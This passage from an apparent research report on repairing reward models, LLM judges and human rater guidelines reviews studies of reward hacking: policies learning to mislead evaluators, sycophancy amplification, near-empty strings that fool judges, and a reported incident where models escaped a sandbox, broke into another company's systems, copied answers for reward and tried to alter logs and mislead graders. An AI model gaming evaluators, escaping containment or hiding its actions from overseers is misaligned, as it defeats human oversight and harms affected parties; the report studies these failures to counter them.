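Training the evaluator and the policy together can fail in other ways. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment called URPO, in which a model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator without external human preference data. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) alternates between training a policy and its grading rubric, and reports that switching at fixed or random intervals gave worse results than switching based on the state of the rewards.

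### Labels, compute and time

The methods differ most in who labels the new examples. The table gives the main costs of each.

| Method | Source of new labels | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rounds (Wolf and colleagues) | Gold model standing in for raters, 1,000 prompts per round | A full policy run in every round |
| Cooper | A verifier, plus solutions rewritten by a model | A reward model update at every step |
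| Adv-RM | Assumed: the attack is always the worse answer | 16 hours per round, on up to 16 processors |
| ARES | The attacking model and a judge | 13 hours on 8 processors, including policy repair |
| Pessimistic fine-tuning | None | 64 answers per prompt while fine-tuning |
| Dynalize | A judge | A judge's check of every output |

All compute figures here are for Nvidia A100 chips. Bukharin and colleagues put ordinary training of a reward model and a policy, each with 8 billion parameters, at 224 chip-hours. Two rounds of Adv-RM raise the total to 672. ARES uses smaller models and takes 13 hours, or 104 chip-hours.

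These figures allow a rough account of the five stages of refresh time:

1. Notice. The reward model's own score usually gives no warning, since it keeps rising. The developer needs an outside benchmark or people who read samples. The sudden jump towards the maximum reward that Hong and colleagues saw would be easier to spot.
2. Diagnose. Someone has to work out what the overrated outputs have in common, which is hard from single examples, because a reply that opens with "Okay" looks harmless alone. Attack methods combine this stage with the first. The search took 9 hours for ARES and 12 for each round of Adv-RM.
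3. Repair. Fitting the reward model took 2.5 hours for ARES and 4 for Adv-RM. Gathering labels from people takes far longer, and the weekly updates at Anthropic in 2022 suggest a round takes days.
4. Check. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is quick to measure but says little about exploits. According to Bukharin and colleagues, the only known reliable test is to train a policy against the new reward model and see how long it takes to start hacking. For a model of 8 billion parameters, a normal run takes 12 hours on 16 chips.
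5. Redeploy. Swapping the reward model is quick. Deciding what to do with the policy is not, because the safest choice in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues was to start it again from the beginning.

For a model of that size, a search, a refit and a trial run take about 28 hours in total, even without human labels, while the entire policy run takes 12 hours. The policy run would finish before the corrected reward model was ready, so this kind of retraining improves the next run. Cooper and Dynalize work during a run because they skip the search and the trial, and Cooper also uses a verifier.

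Longer runs have time for more rounds of human labels. Beam's reinforcement learning lasted four weeks, enough for about four weekly rounds, one more than Wolf and colleagues needed to reach their plateau. But if the policy restarted each round, those four weeks would become four separate one-week runs, and only the last would produce the final model.

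## When does retraining with the same raters make an exploit worse?

Retraining the reward model helped in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where the gold model that supplied the labels was correct by definition. Human raters make mistakes, and a policy can learn to cause them. If raters prefer an exploit to honest work, each new round of their labels trains the reward model to score the exploit higher.

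### Model error and rater error

Let h be the value that raters' choices imply for an output. The gap between the output's true value r\* and its reward model score r̃ then splits into two parts:

r\* − r̃ = (r\* − h) + (h − r̃)

Model error, h − r̃, is the reward model's error in predicting what raters would choose, and fresh labels reduce it. Rater error, r\* − h, is the raters' own error in judging the output. Fresh labels from the same raters can't reduce it, because those labels are samples of h.

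In the greatest-common-divisor task, a reward model might overrate the shortcut. A rater who runs the function at *a* = 15 rejects it, and enough of these labels correct the reward model. But if raters try only 3 and 7, they see two right answers and approve the shortcut, so retraining on their labels reinforces the error.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests a way to tell the two errors apart. It measures how strongly a suspected bias correlates with human preferences and with a reward model's preferences on the same altered answers. If the reward model's correlation is much stronger, the model is exaggerating a pattern in its data, and new labels should help. If both correlations are strong, new labels will probably repeat the bias.

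### What a 60% preference becomes

Suppose raters compare a persuasive wrong answer with a plain right one and choose the wrong one 60% of the time. If d is the reward model's score gap in favour of the wrong answer, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

−0.6 · ln P − 0.4 · ln(1 − P), where P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The loss is lowest at P = 0.6, so the fitted gap tends to d = ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. With 100 labels, the standard error is about 0.20, and the gap has roughly a one in forty chance of favouring the right answer. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is 0.02 and that chance is practically zero. More labels therefore make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong ranking.

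Careless raters do less harm. If raters prefer the right answer 90% of the time when paying attention but choose at random on a fifth of the pairs, they pick it 82% of the time overall, so the labels still favor the right answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models generally tolerate random mistakes fairly well but learn mistakes that all lean in one direction.

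Training the policy then magnifies the gap. Under the drift penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the gap. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 58, so a policy that began by giving each answer half the time would end up giving the wrong one 98% of the time. Even the shift in raters' preference from 50% to 53% that *Rater State Bias* uses as an illustration would move the policy from 50% to 77%. Real training only approximates this ideal, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

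In *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), each answer ended with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters voted with planted biases that averaged about one point on the reward scale. The policy was trained on their comparisons through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. At first it signed with names from each group equally often, but by the end it chose names from the favoured group with a probability of 0.96.

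The raters' 60% error rate may also rise between rounds, since the policy's new outputs are the ones the last reward model scored highly. If raters choose the wrong answer 70% of the time in the next round, the refitted gap is 0.85, and retraining has doubled the reward for the exploit.

### When every answer contains the exploit

If both answers in a pair contain an exploit, its effects on their scores cancel, so the rater's choice provides no information about the exploit.

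Suppose a share q of the policy's outputs contain the exploit and the developer draws two at random for each comparison. A comparison is informative about the exploit when exactly one output contains it, which has probability 2q(1 − q). Of 1,000 comparisons, about 500 are informative when q is 50%, 180 when it is 90%, and only 20 when it is 99%. At 99%, even if raters learned to recognise the exploit, their new judgments would barely change the reward model. A developer who trains only on the latest round also discards the older comparisons, collected when informative pairs were common.

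Ferrara and colleagues prove that even informative pairs can't reveal the bias that raters share. For example, three raters might vote as though a feature were worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 points. The feature may be worthless, with the raters biased by those amounts, or it may be worth 0.5, with biases of −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Both explanations predict the same votes on every pair. Comparisons can therefore measure only how raters differ from one another, and hiring more raters from the same population doesn't help.

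### Where repeated retraining settles

A reward model influences the data it is later retrained on, because the policy learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this situation in general. In its example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank keeps refitting its model on the resulting data, it may reach a model that refitting no longer changes, which the paper calls performatively stable. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that results from using it.

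"Performative Prediction" uses a biased coin to show how the value that retraining settles on can differ from the best one. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The prediction influences the coin, whose true probability of heads is ½ + (μ + εθ)X. Refitting the model on data that θ produced gives a new parameter of μ + εθ. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at zero, successive refits give 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and the process settles at 0.25. The best value is higher, at μ / (1 − 2ε) or about 0.33, because a larger θ makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

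A reward model is retrained on raters' comparisons between outputs of a policy trained on the current reward model. Retraining settles once the reward model correctly predicts the raters' choices among those outputs. This can happen even if every output contains an exploit, as long as the raters approve of it. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is then high, and another round changes nothing. The performatively optimal point, where loss is lowest after the policy adapts to the reward model, would be no safer, because the loss measures disagreement with raters. If a policy fooled every rater in the same way, their choices would be very easy to predict.

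Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and the data change only slightly when the model changes. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal points lie close together. The loss of a large neural network is not convex, so these guarantees don't cover a reward model built on one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that even with a strongly convex loss, the only stable point can be the worst point, by an arbitrarily large margin, if the data respond strongly enough to the model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) concludes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

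### An experiment with misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure rater error directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually uses a reward model, and had people check outputs from before and after training. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs.

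The experiments used two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests each on average, so the reward approximated their checks by testing whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

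Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
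| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reproduces the Chatbot Arena result with a fall of 1.8 points. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. But the trained model's wrong programs were more tangled and broke in less obvious places. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the program the model wrote before training passed 58.3%.

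Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward model never received the passage. When they reran the original setup, the policy gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

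They repeated the Chatbot Arena condition with a newer model that had a longer context window. They gave both the policy and the reward model enough of the passage and prompted for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. When they shortened the context again but kept the other changes, the policy learned very little, but it didn't trade accuracy for reward. So the original result depended on the model or the prompting as well as the shortened context.

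Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three conditions and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They also found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts, but didn't test how much that mattered. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information is part of realistic evaluation, where people can't check everything. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. It is better evidence about an extreme case of rater error, in which no source of reward could identify the right answer, so only persuasiveness could be rewarded, and more labels of the same kind would not have changed that.

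*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, while all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured became more common in a simulated marketplace.

Many simulations can't show this failure because they take their labels from the true reward, which sets h equal to r\* and makes rater error zero. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward instead, correctness improved and false positives rose much less. The gold-model experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Wolf and colleagues take their labels from the true reward, so their encouraging results on retraining apply only to model error. To include rater error, a simulation has to take its labels from a judge that knows less than the final scorer.

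### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy is a common example of rater error, because people may prefer an answer that agrees with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it as agreeing with a user's false belief and work out when training increases it. Let p be the share of the original policy's answers to a prompt that agree with the false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r̃/β) over those answers, and m₀ the average over answers that correct the user. Under ideal training, the share that agree rises by

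p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(r̃/β) over all answers. Sycophancy increases if m₁ exceeds m₀. If every agreeing answer scores 0.41 above every correcting one and β is 0.1, a policy that agreed 30% of the time ends up agreeing 96% of the time. A policy that agreed only 0.1% of the time ends up at about 5%. A model that is sure of its facts leaves the reward much less to amplify.

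Weak optimisation favours agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average. According to Shapira and colleagues, if the Bradley-Terry formula fits raters' preferences, this happens only when the log-odds of raters choosing agreement are positive on average, across pairs where one answer agrees with an error and the other corrects it. It is not enough for raters to prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose they choose agreement 60% of the time on nine pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth, where the error is glaring. The nine pairs contribute 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.6, so the average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction. Strong optimisation can still favour agreement if a few agreeing answers score extremely highly.

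One test of how often real reward models favour agreement used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, public reward models scored 64 generated responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers made the policy more sycophantic, and on the others it made the policy less so. The test doesn't show whether the raters or the reward models caused the preference for agreement.

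Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception, but they haven't tested this. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that findings on RLHF and sycophancy are mixed partly because studies count how often a model changes its answer under pressure. That count combines how hard the user's claim pushes the model with how firmly the model held its answer, and training after the initial stage mostly changes the firmness.

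### Bringing in outside information

A developer can't use comparisons to detect a bias that all raters share, so the correction has to come from somewhere else. In some cases the developer can specify it directly. Ferrara and colleagues add a bias term for each rater and a named feature, such as length, and train the policy to keep its use of the feature near the starting policy's rate. This removed 81–95% of the planted shift. With 227 real raters, it removed about half of the extra length that ordinary training added.

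The developer has to know the feature in advance. When Ferrara and colleagues named only one of two planted biases, the other stayed in the policy. If the starting policy already overuses the feature, the developer can set a target rate instead, as Ferrara and colleagues did to bring a biased policy back to an even split. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from answers that agree with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the gap. They prove that their penalty is the smallest change that prevents amplification, but they haven't tested it in training. It also needs a detector that recognises both agreement and falsehood.

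Experts with more time can relabel a small sample, which can then be used to correct the ordinary raters' labels. Suppose ordinary raters choose the persuasive wrong answer in 60% of 10,000 pairs. Experts relabel 200 of those pairs and choose the wrong answer in 10% of them, compared with 61% for the ordinary raters on the same 200. Subtracting this 51-point difference from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 9%, and the fitted gap becomes 2.3 in favour of the right answer.

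In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar correction at every training step. They prove that the precision of an unbiased correction depends on the number of trusted labels, almost regardless of how many cheap ones the developer adds. Their method relies more on trusted labels when the cheap ones are inaccurate. When raters are fooled, then, the number of expert labels limits the correction's precision. Applying this result to human raters is an extrapolation, because their cheap labeller was an AI model. The trusted sample must also resemble the rest of the data, so experts would have to relabel the current policy's outputs in every round.

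People often judge advice better once they have seen its results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products while the customer could not. A language model played the customer, bought something and rated the assistant. When the simulated customer gave its rating right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One assistant falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted.

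When the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the assistant, satisfaction and real value rose together. This works even if the simulated outcome is inaccurate, as long as it doesn't depend on the assistant's claims, because then the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. A study with real users also found better outcomes and higher satisfaction. Simulation avoids waiting days or weeks for real outcomes, but it works only for advice whose consequences a model can predict reasonably well.

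A developer can build contrast pairs, in which one answer contains the exploit and the other doesn't. This restores the informative comparisons that disappear once every answer contains the exploit. If the same fooled raters label the pairs, they will still choose the wrong answer 60% of the time, so the label has to come from a known fact, as when Cooper used a verifier to confirm that a rewritten solution was wrong. If the data contain 1,000 ordinary pairs with a 60% preference for the wrong answer, adding 200 correctly labelled contrast pairs brings the reward gap to zero, and adding 1,000 turns it into 0.85 in favour of the right answer. This assumes that the reward model treats both sets alike. If the contrast pairs look artificial, it may learn to rank them correctly and keep its old preference elsewhere.

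Giving raters tools helps only if the tools reveal errors the policy hasn't learned to hide. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, programming evaluators could write and run their own tests, but they still accepted more wrong programs after the policy was trained. Wen and colleagues also note that other aids, such as written critiques and debates between models, are mostly untested on subtle, misleading errors.

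The policy may be a poor assistant to raters. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models to persuade, then asked them to judge fabricated claims from three stages of training. The fabrications became more obvious as training went on, but the models became worse at recognising them.

Sometimes raters mainly need to see more of what the policy did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a policy that works in a command line while raters read only a log file. The policy can earn better ratings by hiding error messages than by avoiding errors. New ratings based on the same log would keep rewarding the policy for hiding them, but raters who saw the original output could penalize that.

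## Can a language-model judge be fixed by rewriting its prompt, or must it be retrained?

A judge works from written instructions, so a developer can change how it grades without collecting labels or training anything. If new instructions don't help, the developer can add rubric items, add a second judge that checks only for the exploit, switch to another model, or fine-tune the judge on examples of the exploit.

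### A judge that rewarded empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a training run that collapsed. A 7-billion-parameter policy answered questions, and a 72-billion-parameter judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. During training, the responses shrank to under 30 tokens (words or parts of words). On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the policy's outputs contained only the words "Thought Process:", yet the judge marked about 90% of its outputs correct.

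The team then gave a range of judges ten such strings as answers to questions from five benchmarks. The strings included a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67% of these empty answers on average, GPT-4o 15%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 6%.

### Rewriting the instructions

The judges' prompt already included an instruction to answer no if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Qwen2.5-72B still accepted the single word "Solution" 69% to 91% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A developer could add a line to the prompt that names this word, but the policy could switch to one of many similar phrases. A search of 1.5 million short texts for close matches to the known strings turned up "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted as the answer to half of a set of school word problems.

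Judges that grade against rubrics also fail to follow clear instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained policies on medical and science questions and used a panel of three stronger models to check the judges' verdicts. Under the grading prompt, an item counted as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it. Yet in a third of the 53,447 items that judges wrongly credited, the answer supplied only one of the required parts.

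Neither study tested a judge before and after adding a line about a specific exploit to its prompt. Such a line would probably stop the exact behaviour it names, but these results give little reason to expect it to do more.

Larger changes to the prompt had larger effects. Zhao and colleagues asked the judge to reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. Separately, they removed the question from the prompt, so the judge saw only the response and the reference answer. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-72B accepted an empty answer.

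| Benchmark | Standard prompt | Reasoning and majority vote | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 87.6% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Harder school mathematics | 78.7% | 81.0% | 2.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 54.0% | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| Questions from many subjects | 51.4% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Open-ended reasoning | 62.3% | 34.5% | 50.1% |

Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of the policy's. Removing the question from the judge's prompt prevents this. But a judge often needs the question to decide whether two free-text answers mean the same thing, so they recommend removing it only for mathematics.

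### Adding rubric items

Some exploits come from the rubric, so even a judge that applies it perfectly will reward them. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a medical policy with its untrained version. With the rubric, a panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% for avoiding a fault.

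The obvious repair is a penalty item, which an answer satisfies by avoiding the fault. It needs enough weight to matter. Suppose an honest answer earns 6 of 10 points and an exploit earns 8. After the developer adds a penalty item with weight w, the scores are

honest: (6 + w) / (10 + w)  exploit: 8 / (10 + w)

With w = 1 the exploit still wins, 0.73 to 0.64. It stops winning only when w exceeds 2, the number of points it gained. If the judge detects the fault only half the time, w must exceed 4.

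Writing penalty items for individual prompts takes much longer than writing one item that covers every prompt, and the medical training set alone had 12,519 prompts. But a policy can satisfy a shared item on every prompt with the same trick. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organized", whatever the content.

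One remedy leaves the rubric unchanged but ignores a random 30–50% of its items at each training step, so no trick is rewarded every time. In the largest model tested, this raised the score that a stronger judge gave late in training by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. Quality still declined after its peak. On the science questions, it fell by 16.4 points when training ignored about half the items, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

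### A second judge for one exploit

A second judge can look for a single feature and change the reward when it finds it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this arrangement to create exploits. Their reward was

ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. A developer who has found an exploit can reverse the sign, so that the feature costs half a point. Beam's second judge went further and cancelled the reward of confirmed hacks.

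This works without changing the ordinary judge's prompt, but it requires another model call for every output and covers only the named feature. The policy learned the bonus feature sooner when early answers that contained it were also more likely to be good. Penalising such a feature would lower the reward for many of those good answers, so the exploits that appear first may be the hardest to penalise without also penalising honest work.

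### Switching to a stronger model

Mahmoud and colleagues trained one set of policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel far more often. At regular intervals, they measured the share of rubric items newly credited by the judge that the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

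The stronger judge made about one seventh as many mistakes, but they were of the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. A stronger model therefore makes each exploit succeed less often but eliminates none of them. It also costs more. Yang and colleagues' evaluation judge cost 20 times as much per token as their training judge, so they ran it only every 20 steps.

A larger model isn't always harder to fool. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the empty answers, about a fifth of the rate for the 72-billion-parameter version. In that family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters best combined accuracy with resistance to the strings.

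In the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, each policy had the same judge throughout training, so the results don't show whether a policy that has already learned to fool a weak judge would recover if the judge were replaced.

### Fine-tuning the judge

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 180,000 examples. Of these, 160,000 came from an existing dataset of real attempts at questions, which Qwen2.5-72B had labelled correct or incorrect. For the other 20,000, they had GPT-4o-mini solve questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it incorrect. In a typical first sentence, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it needed to find an average. None of the ten test strings appeared among these 20,000 examples.

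| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the 160,000 attempts | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Fine-tuned on all 180,000 examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The improvement from fine-tuning carried over to strings the judge had not seen, including punctuation marks that look nothing like the added sentences. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary attempts, which taught the judge the grading task. The adversarial examples mainly fixed the remaining weaknesses.

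The added examples did little harm to normal grading. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on one public test of judges and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder version. However, the 160,000 labels came from a model that makes mistakes, and the new judge may have learned some of those mistakes, just as a reward model learns the errors of its raters.

This is good evidence that retrained weights generalise further than a line in a prompt, but only within one family of exploits. The tests used fixed, nearly empty strings, and a policy training against the new judge would search for other exploits. Zhao and colleagues suggest studying phrases near the end of a solution, such as claims to have checked the work. The task also had reference answers, which most rubric-graded work lacks.

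### Re-grading a fixed set

Any of these changes can affect the grade of every output, so the developer needs to test the new judge before using it. The basic test is to keep a set of outputs with trusted labels, grade them with the old and new judges, and count the exploits that still earn reward and the honest answers that no longer do.

Suppose the set has 100 exploits and 400 honest answers, and the results are as follows (the numbers are invented).

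| Judge | Exploits rewarded | Honest answers rewarded | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 | 380 | 78% |
| New | 5 | 352 | 89% |

The 11-point rise in overall accuracy hides a drop of 28 in the number of honest answers the judge accepts. The developer should also compare the two judges answer by answer. If the new judge accepts 10 honest answers that the old one rejected, it also rejects 38 that the old one accepted.

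The set used to test a judge must contain exploits. Zhao and colleagues measured how well judges agreed with human verdicts on 500 ordinary answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88 and Qwen2.5-7B only 0.80, yet the larger model accepted five times as many empty answers, so a test on ordinary answers alone would have favoured the wrong judge. It also helps to keep some exploits out of the repair, as Zhao and colleagues did, to test whether the change works on exploits that weren't used to make it.

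A new judge that rejects all 100 exploits in a small test set could still have a true error rate of about 3%. At that rate, if all sixteen attempts at a task use the exploit and the judge's errors are independent, at least one attempt earns reward 39% of the time. If only one does, GRPO gives it a large advantage of 3.9. The labels should come from people or from running code, since Rajan found that a judge wrongly approved many repair tests.

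### What happens to the reward scale

Judges differ in how generous they are. Mahmoud and colleagues found that on science questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of rubric items and wrongly rejected 4.4%, so its average score was 15.4 points too high if all items have equal weight. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 5.5% and 2.4%, an excess of 3.1 points. Switching from the first judge to the second would lower the average reward by about 12 points even if the policy did not change. A developer who saw only the reward curve might think the policy had become worse.

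GRPO is mostly unaffected by such a shift, because it compares attempts at the same task with each other, and subtracting the same amount from every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. This works only if the same judge scores the whole group. Suppose sixteen equally good attempts are in progress when the developer switches judges. If the old judge gives eight of them 0.62 and the new judge gives the other eight 0.50, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half had passed a test and half had failed. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring all attempts at a prompt on the same rubric items within a step.

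Some uses of the reward do depend on its absolute level or spread:

- An alarm that goes off when the average reward crosses a threshold needs a new threshold.
- If a run adds a judge's score to a verifier's, a change in the judge's spread alters the balance between them.
- In algorithms that don't standardise rewards, a judge whose scores vary half as much has half the pull against the drift penalty.

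Scores from before and after a change to the judge aren't comparable. A developer can connect them by grading the same stored outputs with both judges and recording the difference, but that difference goes out of date as the policy changes. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, the gap between the training judge and the stronger one widened from 29 to 44 points. A separate judge that never changes and never supplies reward gives a more dependable record of progress.

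### Grading how a task was done

Judges that see only the final result can't tell an honest solution from a copied one. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces part of this behaviour to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original into its submission and received the reward.

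OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announced that the company was making wider use of process graders, which assess how a model worked as well as whether it finished. They can reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The test that led to the break-in had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board.

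The effect on training could be large. Suppose one of sixteen attempts at an impossible task cheats and the other fifteen stop and report the problem. If a process grader gives the cheat 0 and the others 1, the cheat's advantage is −3.9 instead of the +3.9 it would get from an ordinary verifier.

But such a grader creates new ways to earn reward. If reporting a broken task earns as much reward as solving it, a policy may learn to call difficult tasks broken, so the grader needs reliable information about which tasks really are broken. Cheating is also hard to distinguish from ingenuity in training because, as OpenAI acknowledges, finding shortcuts can be desired behaviour.

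A process grader also reads more text that the policy wrote. Models in the incident tried to erase or alter their message logs and printed text meant to mislead the automated graders. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders see. OpenAI announced the expansion without reporting how it had affected training.

Scoring the policy's private reasoning also risks teaching the policy to hide that reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's discovery that some of its graders had been scoring this reasoning by mistake. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which offered evidence that the reasoning remained useful for monitoring.

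### Choosing a repair, and how long it takes

None of these studies timed a judge repair, so the times below are rough estimates.

| Change | Time to make | Exploits it reaches | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the prompt | Minutes | The named behaviour; a change in what the judge sees can reach more | Grades that depended on the old prompt |
| Add rubric items | Minutes for a shared item, days or more for many prompts | Faults the rubric left out | The balance between items |
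| Add a second judge | Hours | One named feature | Honest answers with that feature |
| Switch models | Hours | Many, but none completely | The reward scale and the budget |
| Fine-tune the judge | Hours to days | Related exploits it has not seen | Grades on any output, in ways that are hard to predict |

A developer can combine prompt changes with retraining, using a prompt edit or second judge to limit an exploit immediately while collecting examples for fine-tuning. The examples have to be diverse, or the retrained judge may learn to reject only one version of the exploit.

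The five stages of refresh time then look like this:

1. Notice. As with reward models, the rising score gives no warning, so this is probably the slowest stage. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, quality peaked around step 240, which only the stronger judge's scores revealed. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal that needs no second judge. They showed the policy the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.
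2. Diagnose. Judges can explain their verdicts in words, which reward models usually can't. Mahmoud and colleagues gave a language model the explanations of the judge and the panel, and had it describe each mistake in a sentence. If the panel rejects an answer when it applies the same rubric, the judge is at fault. If the panel rejects it only without the rubric, the rubric is.
3. Repair. A new line takes minutes. Fine-tuning a small judge should take a few hours once the examples exist, about as long as refitting a reward model of similar size.
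4. Check. Re-grading a few hundred outputs takes minutes, but labelling them takes much longer. Five of the researchers independently labelled the 500 answers that Zhao and colleagues used. A developer who prepares this set before training begins only needs to add the new exploit.
5. Redeploy. The developer lets the old judge finish the groups already in progress, switches between training steps, and records a new baseline for the reward. At the pace of about an hour per step in *LEGO-RL*, a prompt edit could be in use within a step or two of the diagnosis. The policy would still have whatever habits it had learned from the old judge.

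## How are human raters and their guidelines changed, and how long does it take?

A new prompt changes an AI judge's next verdict, but human raters have to read a new rule, understand it as its writer intended, and then label thousands of outputs before a reward model can learn from it. Developers can rewrite the guidelines, retrain and retest the raters, replace some of them, or give them more time or better tools. They can also mix in known-answer items, comparisons whose right answer the developer already knows.

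### A rule the raters never had

A gap in the guidelines can become an exploit. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise online posts and news articles. Their instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. After 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for posts and 98% for news. Raters preferred its summaries of posts to human-written ones 96% of the time.

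Ziegler and colleagues give two explanations for why raters rewarded copying. Copied sentences are usually true, so raters who followed the instructions rewarded them. Some raters may also have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, because it is easy to check. A new rule could fix the first problem, but raters trying to save time may find another shortcut.

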